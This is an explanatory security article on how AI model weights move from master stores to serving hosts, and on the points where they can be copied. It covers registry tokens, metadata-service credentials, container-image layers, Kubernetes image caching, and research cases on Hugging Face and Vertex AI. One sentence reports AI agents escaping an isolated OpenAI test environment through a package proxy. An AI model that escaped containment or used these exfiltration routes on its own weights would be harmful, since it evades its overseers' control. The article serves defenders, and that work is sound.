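# How AI model weights are distributed to inference servers, and where they can be stolen on the way

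## How model weights reach a serving host

Once trained, the kind of AI model behind a chatbot consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively small program that does arithmetic with them. Training adjusts the weights over weeks or months, and they then stay fixed until the developer releases a new version. A company that offers the model to the public keeps a master copy of the weight files in central storage and puts further copies on the machines that answer users' requests. A popular model can require hundreds or thousands of these machines, often in several countries.

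Anyone who obtains a complete copy of the weights can run the model. RAND (2024), the American research organisation, based its study of weight theft on this point and graded defences in five security levels. A thief avoids the cost of training a leading model (RAND cites a reported $78 million for GPT-4) and needs only hardware to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the arrangement of its layers. RAND put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. The thief might work out the architecture from the weights. RAND knew of at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

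These models can be up to terabytes in size, which RAND expects to make an unauthorised copy easier to notice or stop. But they also have to be online almost all the time, which limits how far an operator can restrict access to them.

### Hosts, replicas and clusters

A serving host is a server with accelerators, which are GPUs or similar chips that do the model's arithmetic quickly. Eight per server is common. The host also has ordinary processors and memory, and usually a fast local flash drive (NVMe). A program called an inference engine, such as the widely used open-source vLLM, loads the weights into the accelerators' own memory and answers requests.

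A replica is one running instance of a model, loaded and ready to answer. The hardware it needs depends on the model. *InstantInfer* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on accelerators with 141 GB of memory each. A 30-billion-parameter model fitted on one accelerator, a 70-billion-parameter model took two, and DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, took all eight in the server. The largest models can spread over several hosts.

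A cluster is a group of hosts managed together. Many operators manage their clusters with Kubernetes, open-source software that assigns programs to hosts and restarts programs that fail. In Kubernetes, a host is called a node, and a pod is a set of one or more containers that the software places together on a node.

### How large the files are

The size of a model's weights is the number of parameters (the individual learned numbers) times the bytes each takes. A parameter takes two bytes at 16-bit precision, one byte at 8-bit, and half a byte at 4-bit.

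Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses a four-bit weight format called MXFP4, according to its data sheet, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. At half a byte per parameter, the weights would take up 1.4 TB, but Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, reports that the files on Hugging Face, the public site for sharing models, total 1.56 TB. Part of the difference comes from the format, which adds one shared 8-bit scale for every 32 weights and raises the calculated size to about 1.49 TB. The rest probably comes from parts of the model that Moonshot AI kept at higher precision. Each token uses only 104 billion of the parameters, but a replica has to hold all 2.8 trillion because the next token may use different ones.

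The same arithmetic holds for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another open-weight model. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) lists 1.6 trillion parameters, and NVIDIA's *ModelExpress*, a post about software for moving weights around a cluster, gives the file size as 806 GiB (865 GB). That is 0.54 bytes per parameter, which fits the mixed precision listed in NVIDIA's software catalogue, with four bits per parameter for most of the model and eight for the rest.

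The precision of a model's weights can affect its storage size and loading time more than its parameter count does. Yuan and colleagues point out that Llama-3.1-405B takes more storage and loads more slowly than DeepSeek-R1, which has far more parameters, because Llama's weights are 16-bit and DeepSeek-R1's are 8-bit.

### From the master copy to the accelerator

The developer first uploads the finished model files to a registry or an object store, both of which hold large files and serve them to authorised clients. The upload, often called a checkpoint, includes the weights, usually split across many files, and small configuration files that the engine needs. An operator with hosts in several regions then typically copies the checkpoint to a store in each one, so that hosts can read it from nearby.

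When a replica starts, its host downloads the files from the regional store to the local drive. The engine reads them into host memory, then copies them to accelerator memory over the PCIe link that connects the accelerators to the rest of the server. If the replica uses several accelerators, each receives its share of the weights. According to *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), the weights then stay in accelerator memory for as long as the replica serves, and the engine reads them at every step of computation without changing them.

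Some systems skip a stage. NVIDIA's ModelExpress can stream weights from an object store through a small reusable buffer in host memory, without writing the checkpoint to the local drive. On suitable hardware, it can also read weights from the drive straight into accelerator memory, or fetch them from the accelerators of another host that already serves the model. Each shortcut saves time and removes a place where a full copy would otherwise remain. Without a local file, the host needs access to a store or a peer every time it starts a replica.

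Encryption covers the early part of this path and runs out towards the end.

| Where the weights are | Usual state |
|---|---|
| Master store and regional stores | Encrypted on disk; the service decrypts them for any caller with permission |
| Network between store and host | Encrypted in transit, normally with TLS, the protocol that also protects web traffic |
| Host drive | Varies; where the drive is encrypted, software on the running host still reads plaintext |
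| Host memory | Plaintext, unless the host uses confidential computing |
| Link from host to accelerator | Plaintext, unless host and accelerator both use confidential computing |
| Accelerator memory | Plaintext |

The disk encryption in the first and third rows protects the weights if someone steals a disk. It doesn't protect them from someone who has a valid credential for the store or has taken over the host, because the system decrypts the data for them automatically. An operator can add protection by encrypting the files separately before upload, usually with envelope encryption, in which a second key protects the key that encrypts the data. The host then holds ciphertext until it obtains the key.

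The engine still needs the actual weight values. Confidential computing, a hardware feature that isolates a program's memory from the machine's owner and operating system, encrypts traffic between the host and the accelerator. According to Jain and colleagues, it controls who may access the accelerator's memory but does not encrypt the contents, because decrypting the weights at every step would slow the computation too much. They also write that most inference today runs without confidential computing because it causes a slowdown of roughly 10 to 20%. They give no count of deployments, so "most" is best taken as an informed guess.

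### Why operators keep copies close

The time from launching a new replica to its first answer is called the cold start. Yuan and colleagues report that cold starts occur when a request arrives for a model that no host is running, when a burst of traffic exceeds what the running replicas can handle, when the weights or configuration change, and when a replica recovers from a crash. In their measurements, a running replica answers a request of ordinary length in less than a second, while one that has to start first takes about 50 seconds for models under 10 billion parameters and about 300 seconds for models over 400 billion.

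Loading weights can account for much of that wait. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, vLLM took 236 seconds to start Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model with 235 billion parameters, and spent 162 of those seconds loading weights. Their server could read from network storage at up to 50 GB/s. At two bytes per parameter, the files would total about 470 GB, which the link could in principle have delivered in under ten seconds. Yuan and colleagues attribute the slow loading to the way the engine fetches the model piece by piece, in reads too small and irregular for the storage to work well. Their rewritten loader reached almost 80% of the link's theoretical speed. Distance is therefore only part of the problem, and an operator with storage this fast could remove much of the delay with better software.

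This measurement seems to conflict with *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which found that loading weights took only 5 to 11% of a cold start. For a 7-billion-parameter model, loading took 6.9 of the 74.3 seconds, and most of the rest went to compiling the model for the hardware and setting up the engine.

The two results are compatible. Kim and colleagues tested models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, whose files are small. They also started without saved compilation results, while Yuan and colleagues had prepared theirs beforehand, which shortens every step except loading. Most importantly, Kim and colleagues' loading was short partly because their files were already on the local drive.

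Weights take much longer to load from remote storage than from a nearby source. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a survey of cloud serving, reports that the FlashServe system made cold starts up to 49 times faster than loading from S3, Amazon's object store. NVIDIA says that startup for DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 8 minutes to 1 minute 44 seconds when weights and compiled code came from a host already serving the model. NVIDIA was testing its own product, though a speedup is to be expected. It also says that ten replicas that each download the model separately pull about 8 TiB of identical data into the cluster.

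Operators therefore have a reason to keep weights near the accelerators, on drives and in memory, even on hosts not currently using them. Memory alone is not enough. Kim and colleagues cite a production trace in which the weights were missing from the host's memory cache for 20 to 46% of model loads.

### An example fleet

As an example, a hypothetical fleet serves one model with 1 trillion parameters at one byte each, so the weights take up 1 TB. This size is realistic, since Mistral (2026) lists 1.05 trillion parameters for its open-weight Mistral Large 4. The fleet has 1,000 serving hosts, 250 in each of four regions, and every host runs one complete replica. Each host can receive 100 gigabits per second, and the master store can send 400 gigabits per second in total. The operator replaces 10% of the hosts every day.

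One terabyte is 8,000 gigabits, so a host with its network link to itself needs at least 80 seconds to fetch the model. If all 1,000 hosts fetch a new version from the master store, they have to share its 400 gigabits per second:

1,000 × 8,000 Gb ÷ 400 Gb/s = 20,000 s

That is over five and a half hours. If the master store instead sends one copy to each region, it finishes in 80 seconds, but each regional store would then have to send 25,000 gigabits per second to supply its 250 hosts at full speed. Few single stores can do that, so operators use local caches, shared filesystems and transfers between hosts.

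Daily replacement adds 100 hosts, each of which needs its own terabyte of weights. If they all downloaded directly from the master store, the transfers would take 2,000 seconds a day, or about 33 minutes.

These volumes weaken RAND's point about size. A terabyte is hard to send out of a company unnoticed, but it is a thousandth of the data that one release moves inside this fleet. Size therefore helps a defender mainly at the network boundary, where transfers that large should be rare.

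Operators seldom publish the size of their fleets. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, did so for one day, and Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces the figures. In the 24 hours from noon on 27 February 2025, Beijing time, DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models together occupied an average of 226.75 hosts and a peak of 278, with eight H800 GPUs in each host, or 2,224 GPUs at the peak. DeepSeek spread each replica over several hosts, so accelerator memory held fewer than 278 complete copies of the weights. The example fleet is between three and four times as large as DeepSeek's and serves a single model, which seems a modest allowance for growth since early 2025.

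### Copies, readers and lifetimes

The example fleet holds the master copy, four regional copies, 1,000 copies on host drives and 1,000 in accelerator memory. Up to 1,000 more may be in host memory, because an operating system keeps recently read files there while it has room. The servers in Yuan and colleagues' tests had 2 TB of memory, enough to hold a file of this size. The fleet can therefore hold up to 3,005 copies at once, all but five of them on serving hosts.

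For every part of the path, it matters how many copies exist, who can read them and how long they last. The same copy can rate very differently on these three measures. There is only one master copy, for example, but it may exist for years, and every host or employee with the right permission can read it. A copy in accelerator memory is normally lost when the replica stops, and few programs can reach it before then. The file on the host's drive remains after the replica stops, and may still be there after several later replicas have run.

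Copies of the weights must be counted carefully because they may not look like the original. ServerlessLLM, a system built for fast cold starts, converts weights into its own format, and Yuan and colleagues note that it needs a separate version for each way of dividing the model among accelerators. An inventory based only on the original file names would miss these converted copies.

Reducing one risk of theft can also increase another. Kim and colleagues' system, CAIRN, replaces the separate copy of the weights for each server with a single copy in a shared memory pool. Every server in the cluster can address the pool directly and loads the weights from it, so every attached server can read that copy. They tested this on two servers with an emulated pool, so it is some way from ordinary practice. Encrypting a file reduces the number of readers but doesn't change the number of copies. Deleting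 files promptly means they exist for less time but requires more downloads.

Weight files on a host's local drives can outlast the copies in accelerator memory. DeepSeek, for example, moved hosts from serving to research and training at night, when demand fell. The replicas on those hosts stopped, and their copies in accelerator memory were lost. Unless the handover process removed them, any weight files on the local drives would have remained, and whoever ran the next job with access to those drives could have reached them.

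## Registries and object stores that hold the master copy

All 1,000 hosts in the example fleet need permission to fetch the weights. A thief who can use that permission can fetch them too, without reading a file on any host's drive. How much the thief gets depends on how the operator sets up access to the store.

An object store, such as Amazon's S3 or Google Cloud Storage, holds files in named buckets. A registry groups files into repositories, tracks their versions and lists the files in each version. Many registries keep their files in an object store, so the same weights may be reachable through either the registry or the object store, each with its own access rules.

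### How a pull works

Pulling an artifact means downloading it from a registry. Most registries follow a standard from the Open Container Initiative (OCI), an industry body. The standard began with container images, which package a program with its files, but it works for any content, including weights.

In the standard's terms, a blob is a piece of stored content, such as one weight file. A manifest is a short document that lists a model's blobs by digest. A digest is a cryptographic hash of a blob's bytes, and in practice two different blobs never have the same one. A pull usually goes as follows:

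1. The host presents a credential and receives a token that allows it to pull, to push (upload), or both.
2. The host sends the token with a request for the manifest. It can name the manifest by its digest or by a tag, a readable label such as "latest".
3. The registry checks whether the token covers that repository and returns the manifest.
4. The host requests each blob that it doesn't already have. The registry sends the blob, or a temporary link to it in an object store.
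5. The host calculates the digest of each blob and compares it with the manifest.

The standard does not strictly define how clients authenticate, according to the container newsletter iximiuz, so the breadth of a token depends on the registry. Amazon's registry, ECR, issues broad tokens. According to Amazon's *Private registry authentication in Amazon ECR*, a token lasts 12 hours, carries the same permissions as the identity that requested it, and works for every ECR registry that identity can access. A host that needs one model therefore receives a token for everything its identity may read.

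ECR then gives the host a download link for each blob it has not cached. AWS's *GetDownloadUrlForLayer* describes the call that returns each link, which is a pre-signed S3 address for one blob. The address contains its own proof of permission, so anyone who obtains it, for example from a log file, can download the blob until the address expires. If the example fleet's model consists of 200 files of 5 GB each, a release to 1,000 hosts produces 200,000 such links, each giving access to one two-hundredth of the model.

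A link that expires within minutes does little harm if someone finds it in an old log. But operators can also create links to an object store themselves, for instance to share a model with a partner, and choose how long they last. If a link is valid for a week, anyone who finds it during that time can download the model, because the store doesn't check who is using the link.

The OCI standard lets clients fetch a blob in pieces so that they can resume an interrupted download. The Open Container Initiative's *OCI Distribution Spec Conformance Redesign* (2026) notes that fetching in pieces is becoming more popular for very large blobs. An operator that wants to notice unusual downloads therefore has to add up the bytes sent to each identity over time, because alerts on single large transfers would miss a model downloaded in small ranges.

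### Permissions that reach too far

The easiest way to let hosts pull from a registry is to give them all the same identity. On Amazon's managed Kubernetes service, EKS, hosts share a role, which is a set of permissions a machine can take on. AWS's *Using Amazon ECR Images with Amazon EKS* lists the permissions this role needs in a policy that applies them to every repository. eksctl, a common tool for creating clusters, uses that policy by default.

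AWS also offers a ready-made policy, *AmazonEC2ContainerRegistryPullOnly*, for hosts that should only download. It improves on AWS's broader policies by preventing a host from overwriting or deleting artifacts, but it still covers every repository. Blocking those actions also does little to prevent theft, because a thief only needs to read.

Object stores allow the same mistake. An example in AWS's *IAM policies*, part of the eksctl guide, gives every host in a group read access to every file in one bucket. That is harmless if the bucket holds a single model, but an operator that copies the example and keeps all its models in one bucket lets each host read all of them.

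Programs on a host can often use the host's identity. Cloud providers run a metadata service, which a host queries at a fixed local address to get its current credentials. A container on the host can query the same address unless the operator blocks access. With those credentials, a container that serves a minor experimental model may be able to read the weights of the company's best model.

Each copy of the store needs its own access rules. An operator with stores in four regions usually has to set permissions in each, and a change to the master store's rules may never reach the other three. A pull-through cache fetches an artifact from another registry when a host first requests it, then keeps a copy for later requests. The cache needs a credential for the upstream registry, which receives requests only from the cache and so can't apply different rules to the hosts behind it. If the cache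 serves any machine that can connect to it, the upstream rules don't protect anything the cache can fetch. AWS's pull-only policy includes permission to start such an import, so a role meant for reading can cause ECR to make another copy.

Caches and proxies also connect networks that an operator may want to keep apart. In July 2026, AI agents got out of an isolated OpenAI test environment through a package proxy and cache.

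In older versions of Kubernetes, a pod could use a private image without presenting credentials if another pod had already pulled it to the same host. Kubernetes (2025) describes a check, added in version 1.33 as an early test feature, that verifies the pod's credentials even if the image is already on the host. According to the current Kubernetes documentation, operators can also make every pod go back to the registry each time it starts.

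### Hugging Face, 2024

In April 2024 the cloud security company Wiz published an investigation of Hugging Face, which lets users upload a model and try it on Hugging Face's own servers. Wiz uploaded a private model in pickle, a Python file format whose files can run code when loaded. Hugging Face scanned pickle files and flagged the dangerous ones, but it ran them anyway because many users still relied on the format.

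The researchers' code ran in a pod on Amazon EKS. From there they could reach the metadata service and assume the host's identity, which Wiz calls a fairly common misconfiguration or insecure default on EKS. With that identity they listed the cluster's pods and read secrets, the stored credentials that programs in the cluster use.

Wiz's two accounts of the case differ on whether the researchers accessed other customers' models. The original post says that they could have, and that the secrets could have had a significant impact in the wrong hands. Wiz's short record of the case says that they did access those models, along with other customers' applications and datasets. The more cautious account is enough to establish the flaw, because the researchers held valid credentials.

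They found a separate problem in Spaces, Hugging Face's service for hosting applications. While Hugging Face built a customer's application into a container image, the customer's code could reach an internal registry that served many customers. The registry did not limit callers to their own images, so anyone who reached it could download or overwrite any image in it. Overwriting another customer's image would have put the attacker's code into that customer's application.

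Wiz recommended using a setting that stops pods from reaching the metadata service and requiring authentication on all registries, including internal ones. Hugging Face said it had resolved all issues related to the exploit and more strictly separated the areas where models run, but it gave no technical details of the changes. It continued to support pickle, with scans and warnings, while urging users to move to safetensors, a format it developed as a secure alternative.

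TechTarget reports that Wiz followed its findings about Hugging Face with similar ones about SAP AI Core and Replicate, another company that runs customers' models.

### Google Vertex AI, 2024 to 2026

Vertex AI is Google's platform for training and deploying models. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has reported several flaws in it. Unit 42's *ModeLeak*, which The Hacker News (2024) covered that November, describes two. Unit 42 tested both in a project it had set up.

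One flaw was in custom jobs, which run a customer's own code as part of training. The code ran under a service agent, an identity that Google creates and manages for the customer. This agent could read, write and delete the contents of every storage bucket in the customer's project. An employee whose only relevant permission was to start a custom job could therefore read every file in those buckets. From the same job, the researchers also downloaded container images from Google's internal repositories, which their original account had no permission to read.

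To exploit the other flaw, Unit 42 changed a model's container image so that it ran the researchers' code, then deployed the model. The code received an identity with read-only permissions, which were enough to list the clusters where Google ran the project's models and to download the image of every deployed model, including those that other teams had deployed.

The same identity could read the buckets where Vertex AI had copied the deployed models' files, including adapters, the small sets of extra weights produced by fine-tuning a large language model on a customer's data. Google's web console greyed out the export button for these models, but anyone with the identity could copy the adapters directly from the bucket. Unit 42 reported reaching adapters but not the weights of Google's underlying models, and the models and adapters it copied all belonged to its own test project. Google fixed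 both flaws.

In 2026, Unit 42's *Double Agents* reported much the same cause in another part of the platform. The researchers deployed an AI agent, a program that uses a model to carry out tasks, and had it request credentials from the metadata service. It received those of a default service agent that could read every bucket in the customer's project. The credentials also gave access to restricted Google registries that ordinary customer accounts could not reach, and the researchers downloaded container images for part of Vertex AI from them.

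In response, Google documented more clearly which identities Vertex AI uses, changed the deployment process that Unit 42 had used, and confirmed that the service agent could not alter the production images. It also recommended that customers replace the default identity with one of their own that has fewer permissions. Customers have to make that change themselves, so a company that keeps the default may still be running with the wide permissions.

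In 2026, Unit 42 reported a flaw in how Google's software library for Vertex AI uploaded models. The library first put the model in a temporary bucket. If the customer didn't name a bucket, the library built a predictable name from the project's ID and region and didn't check who owned the bucket with that name. An attacker who claimed the name first would have received the customer's model, and could have kept the weights and, if quick enough, swapped in a malicious model for the customer to deploy.

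The Hacker News (2026) reports that Unit 42 notified Google on 5 March 2026. Google added a random part to the bucket name in version 1.144.0 on 31 March and an ownership check in version 1.148.0 on 15 April. When the article appeared, the flaw had no CVE number, the standard identifier many security scanners look for. Operators may therefore have to search for old versions of the library themselves, including in notebooks, training pipelines and production servers.

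Wiz and Palo Alto Networks both sell products that address such problems, so they have an interest in finding them. But Hugging Face and Google accepted the findings and made changes. None of these reports describes a theft by a real attacker.

### What digests and signatures guarantee

A digest lets a client detect a changed file. According to the Open Container Initiative's definition, a client that has received a digest securely can verify content from an insecure source by recalculating the digest. A host can therefore accept weights from a cache it doesn't trust, provided it got the digest securely from somewhere else.

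A host that pulls a model by tag receives the manifest from the same registry as the blobs. Someone who can write to the registry can upload a different model with a matching manifest and move the tag to it, and every blob will still pass the digest check. The operator can prevent this by putting the manifest's digest in the deployment settings instead of a tag.

The developer can also sign the manifest's digest with a private key kept outside the registry. Hosts then use the matching public key to reject any model without a valid signature. Talos Linux, an operating system for Kubernetes hosts, for example, has a signature policy that covers all image pulls, according to its maker, Sidero Labs. But an image policy does not cover weight files that the inference engine downloads from an object store, so the program that loads them needs its own check.

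Hashes and signatures do not stop anyone from reading the weights. RAND recommends them for detecting unauthorised changes to model weights, and recommends encryption and restricted access for preventing theft. With signatures, Hugging Face's customers could have detected an overwritten image, but an attacker could still have downloaded the original. A signature made before upload would have exposed a swapped model on Vertex AI, but only after the real weights had reached the attacker's bucket. A thief could even use signatures to prove to a buyer that a stolen copy is complete and genuine.

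A signature also doesn't prove that the signed file is safe. If a developer signs a pickle file that contains malicious code, the host will verify the signature and then run the code.

### One stolen credential in the example fleet

Suppose the registry behind the example fleet holds 20 models of 1 TB each. The fleet serves one of them, and the other 19 include old versions and a model the company has not yet released. All 1,000 hosts share one identity with access to the whole registry, and tokens last 12 hours, as in ECR.

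A thief who obtains a token from any host can read all 20 TB. This takes just under 27 minutes at the host's full network speed of 100 gigabits per second. If the thief has to send the data out over a 1 gigabit per second connection, each model takes about 2 hours and 13 minutes, so the thief can copy five complete models in the 12 hours.

The alternative is a separate, short-lived credential for each model. Kubernetes (2025) describes how this works for container images in version 1.34. When a pod needs an image, the kubelet, the Kubernetes program on each host, requests a token for the pod's service account, its workload identity. A plug-in exchanges the token for a registry credential, which the registry can limit to the repositories the pod needs. The kubelet also records which service account pulled the image, and a pod with a different account can't use the cached copy without a fresh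 pull.

If the example fleet used one such identity per model and region, with credentials that last ten minutes, a stolen credential would open far less:

| | One credential for the fleet | One per model and region |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts that can obtain it | 1,000 | 250 |
| Models it opens | 20 | 1 |
| Data it opens | 20 TB | 1 TB |
| Models the host doesn't already hold | 19 | 0 |
| Lifetime | 12 hours | 10 minutes |

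The fourth row matters most. A thief who controls a serving host can already read the model on it, so a credential for that model gives the thief nothing more. The fleet-wide credential gives access to 19 more models, including the unreleased one, which no serving host needs.

The shorter lifetime gives only limited protection. At 1 gigabit per second, a thief could copy 75 GB, or 7.5% of the model, in ten minutes, but a thief inside the data centre could copy the entire model in 80 seconds. A thief who stays on the host can also keep requesting new credentials. Expiry mainly protects against the use of credentials that have left the host, for example in a log or a backup.

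Separate identities have limits too. A host that runs pods for several models can obtain credentials for each of them, so the operator also has to control which models share a host. The registry may set its own token lifetime, and a pod that exchanges its identity for an ECR token still gets one that lasts 12 hours. According to *KEP-4412*, the design proposal by aramase and mainred, the Kubernetes feature is on by default but does nothing until the operator configures a plug-in that supports it, and it was still in beta as of version 1.35. The feature applies only to images, so for weights in an object store the operator needs a similar arrangement with the cloud provider, such as a separate role and bucket for each model.

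Revoking access becomes easier, since the operator can cut off one model's pods in one region without interrupting the other 750 hosts. But none of this does much to protect the model that the fleet serves, because all 1,000 hosts still have to read it and a thief needs to compromise only one of them.

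## Weights inside container images

An operator can package a model's weights in the same container image as the inference engine. Each host then pulls only one image, and the operator always knows which weights run with which version of the engine. But most container images are far smaller than a terabyte, and the tools that build and run them keep extra copies at almost every stage.

### Why a deleted file stays in the image

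A build file lists the steps for making an image, such as installing a library or copying in a directory. A program called the builder carries out these steps and saves the file changes from each one as a layer. A layer can add, change or delete files relative to the layer before it, according to a guide to the OCI image format by Quarkslab, a security company. To start a container, the host combines all the layers into one directory tree.

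A step that copies weights into the image creates a layer containing them. No later step can alter that layer, because its digest identifies its exact contents.

If a later build step deletes the weights, the builder adds a layer with a whiteout, a marker that hides a file in the layers below. Debian's copy of the OCI layer specification requires a whiteout for every removal. nemunai.re's *Unveiling Whiteout Files* compares this layering to putting a writable disk on top of a CD-ROM, where every change, including a deletion, goes on the writable disk. Programs in the container can't see the deleted weights, but anyone who can pull the image can read them in the earlier layer.

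Under the specification, a layer also stores a changed file in the same way as a new one, by including the whole file. If the weights take up a terabyte, a step that only changes the owner of the weight files can add a second terabyte to the image.

Converting a model during the build can leave the more valuable original in the image. Suppose a build copies in 2 TB of 16-bit weights, converts them to 1 TB of 8-bit weights and then deletes the originals, each in a separate step. Only the 8-bit files are visible in the container, but the image is 3 TB and still includes the 16-bit weights, which the company may never have meant to put on a serving host.

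A developer can keep the original weights out of the final image by downloading, converting and deleting them in a single build step, because a layer records only the files that exist when the step ends. The developer can also convert the model in a temporary image and copy only the result into the final one. The original weights then never reach the registry, though they can remain on the machine that built the image.

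### Where the layer stays

From the build to the running container, the weights can remain in six places:

1. **Build runner.** This is the machine that runs the build. It holds the weight files that it fetched for the copying step. Companies often share runners between projects, so unless the runner deletes its files after each job, people who don't work on the model may be able to read them.
2. **Builder cache.** The builder keeps the result of each step so that the next build can skip any steps that haven't changed. Some teams also upload this cache to a registry for other runners to use, which makes another copy under a different name.
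3. **Registry.** The registry stores the layer, usually compressed. Deleting an image's tag removes only the label. The layer remains until no manifest refers to it and the registry runs its own clean-up.
4. **Mirrors.** Each regional mirror or pull-through cache keeps its own copy, and often has its own schedule for deleting old ones.
5. **Compressed store on the host.** The container runtime, the program that unpacks images and starts containers, saves each layer in the form in which it arrives.
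6. **Unpacked copy on the host.** The runtime then extracts the layer's files into a directory, and containers read them from there.

A 1 TB image can occupy about 2 TB on a host because the host can store both the compressed image and an unpacked copy. Compression usually saves little because trained weights have few of the repeated patterns that general-purpose compression relies on. Several containers on the same host can share one unpacked copy, so starting a second replica doesn't take up another 1 TB.

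There is little public evidence for this doubling. An operator on Google's developer forum reports, in the thread *Unable to update imageGCHighThresholdPercent and imageGCLowThresholdPercent*, that images ("content and overlays") took up about 60% of a boot disk. Those words match the names that containerd, a widely used runtime, gives its compressed store and unpacked layers, so this operator's hosts probably kept both.

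If the example fleet packaged its model this way, the 1,000 compressed layers would raise its maximum from 3,005 copies to 4,005, not counting any the build left behind. The runtime names each layer after its digest, so a search by file name would miss these copies, as it would miss converted weights.

containerd has a setting that discards compressed layers once it has unpacked them. It is off by default, though some operators and cloud providers turn it on. The setting halves the space that the image needs, but the host can then no longer pass the compressed layer on to other hosts.

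The order of the build steps also affects how many copies of the weights exist. If the build adds the weights before the engine's code, changing the code leaves the weight layer unchanged, and hosts download only the small layers above it. If it adds the weights after the code, changing the code makes the builder copy the weights again. The new layer may have a different digest even though the weights are the same, for example because a timestamp has changed. If it does, hosts download another terabyte and may keep both versions.

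### How often images leak

Companies do leave images where outsiders can reach them. In *Secrets Revealed in Container Images*, Dahlmanns, Sander and colleagues (2023) analysed 337,171 images from Docker Hub, the best-known public registry, and from 8,076 private registries. They found that 8.5% of the images contained secrets, totalling 52,107 private keys and 3,158 API secrets (credentials that programs use to access a service).

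The study did not look for model weights, so its 8.5% figure doesn't estimate how often weights leak. It also sampled only images that outsiders could download, while a developer's most valuable models should be in a closed registry. The study shows that people often fail to notice what an image contains, and a weight file deleted in a later build step is at least as easy to overlook as a key.

Credentials left in an image can also expose weights indirectly. A build step that downloads a model needs a credential for the store that holds it. If the step saves that credential in a file, the credential becomes part of the layer, and anyone who can pull the image may be able to use it to access the store. To avoid this, builders can make the credential available during a single step without saving it in the layer.

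### When Kubernetes removes an image

Kubernetes deletes unused images mainly to free disk space. According to Kubernetes' *Garbage Collection*, the kubelet on each host checks every five minutes whether disk use has passed an upper threshold. If it has, the kubelet deletes unused images, starting with the one unused the longest, until disk use falls to a lower threshold. By default, the thresholds are 85% and 80%, and an image must be at least two minutes old before the kubelet can delete it.

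Disk use may never reach 85% on a large drive, and operators have a reason to keep it lower. By default, the kubelet evicts pods (stops them to free resources) when less than 15% of image storage is free, according to Kubernetes' *Kubelet Configuration (v1beta1)*. An operator that buys larger drives to avoid evictions also delays the removal of old images.

Suppose that each host in the example fleet has a 12 TB drive with 0.5 TB of other files on it, and that the operator releases a new 2 TB version of the model every two weeks. Clean-up starts at 10.2 TB. Four versions bring the total to 8.5 TB, and the fifth brings it to 10.5 TB, so the kubelet then deletes the first. The fifth version arrives eight weeks after the first, which was retired after two weeks, so the host has kept a retired model for six weeks.

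Replacing hosts shortens that time for most of the fleet. If the operator replaces a random 10% of hosts every day, only about 12 of the 1,000 that held the retired version would still be in service after six weeks. An operator that keeps its hosts for months would still have the retired version on nearly all of them.

An operator can instead set a maximum age, which makes the kubelet delete any image that has gone unused for that long, even if the drive is nearly empty. The setting became stable in version 1.35, according to Kubernetes' *KEP-4210* (2023), but its default of zero turns it off. With a maximum age of 48 hours, the host in the example would normally delete the old version about two days after its last use.

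An image can outlast the maximum age. The kubelet doesn't keep a record across restarts of how long an image has gone unused, so each restart begins the count again. If the kubelet always restarts before the count reaches the maximum, age may never trigger a deletion. The kubelet also keeps an image as long as any container made from it exists, even a stopped one. And it can only send the runtime a request to remove an image, so the proposal describes the clean-up as "best effort".

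A short maximum age also increases downloads. The proposal's example is a job that runs weekly with a maximum age of less than a week, so the host has to pull the image again for each run. For a model server, the main drawback is slower rollback, because a host that has deleted the previous version has to download it again. The operator can set the age to cover the period when a rollback is likely.

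Another option is to lower the thresholds. AWS gives instructions for setting them to 70% and 60% on EKS hosts, but Google replied in the forum thread that its managed Kubernetes service did not support changing them at the time. Even with lower thresholds, how long an old version stays on the host depends on the size of the drive. On the 12 TB drive, a threshold of 70% would make the kubelet delete the first version when the fourth arrives, still four weeks after the first was retired.

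### Cached images and other workloads

While an image is on a host, another workload there may be able to use it. Every pod has a pull policy for each of its images. With "Always", the host checks with the registry each time it starts a container. With "IfNotPresent", it contacts the registry only if it doesn't already have the image, and with "Never", it uses only images it already has.

Older versions of Kubernetes let pods reuse each other's private images because the pull policies "IfNotPresent" and "Never" checked only whether the image was on the host. If one team's image contained weights, another team's pod could read them without registry credentials. The person creating the pod had to know the image's name and have permission to run pods on a host that held it, so the risk was mainly in clusters shared by several teams or customers.

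Pinning an image by digest protects against someone moving a tag to a different model, but it could increase this risk. Kubernetes' *Images* says that if a pod names an image by digest and doesn't give a pull policy, Kubernetes uses "IfNotPresent". An operator who pinned every model could therefore turn off the registry check by accident.

Operators could prevent the reuse by forcing the "Always" policy on every pod, and the documentation still recommends this for clusters with several tenants. The registry then checks the pod's credentials each time it starts. If the host already has the layers, it downloads only a few kilobytes, but no pod can start while the registry is unavailable.

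Kubernetes' *KEP-2535* (2021) proposed a check that doesn't always need the registry. The kubelet records each image it pulls and the credentials that worked. When another pod requests the image, the kubelet compares the pod's credentials with that record. If they match, the pod can use the cached copy. If they don't, the kubelet contacts the registry with the new credentials, and the pod starts only if the registry accepts them. Under the "Never" policy, a pod whose credentials don't match fails to start.

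The check has been a beta feature, on by default, since version 1.35. It is not on the list of features that Kubernetes (2026) made stable in version 1.37, released in August 2026. Operators can choose between four settings:

| Setting | Cached images that pods can use without a credential check |
|---|---|
| NeverVerify | All |
| NeverVerifyPreloadedImages (default) | Images that something other than the kubelet put on the host |
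| NeverVerifyAllowlistedImages | Only those preloaded images that the operator has listed |
| AlwaysVerify | None |

After an upgrade, the default setting does not protect images already on the host. When an operator first turns on the check, the kubelet has no records, so it treats those images as preloaded and lets any pod on the host use them. The documentation advises operators to remove sensitive images from each host before turning on the check. In the example fleet, replacing the hosts would have the same effect if the new ones started with empty drives.

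The check also does little when all pods on a host use the same identity to pull images. If the kubelet pulls an image with the host's own credential, it records that every pod on that host may use the image. This happens on Amazon EKS hosts that pull with a shared role. To keep one team's model from another team's pods, the operator needs separate credentials for each pod or service account.

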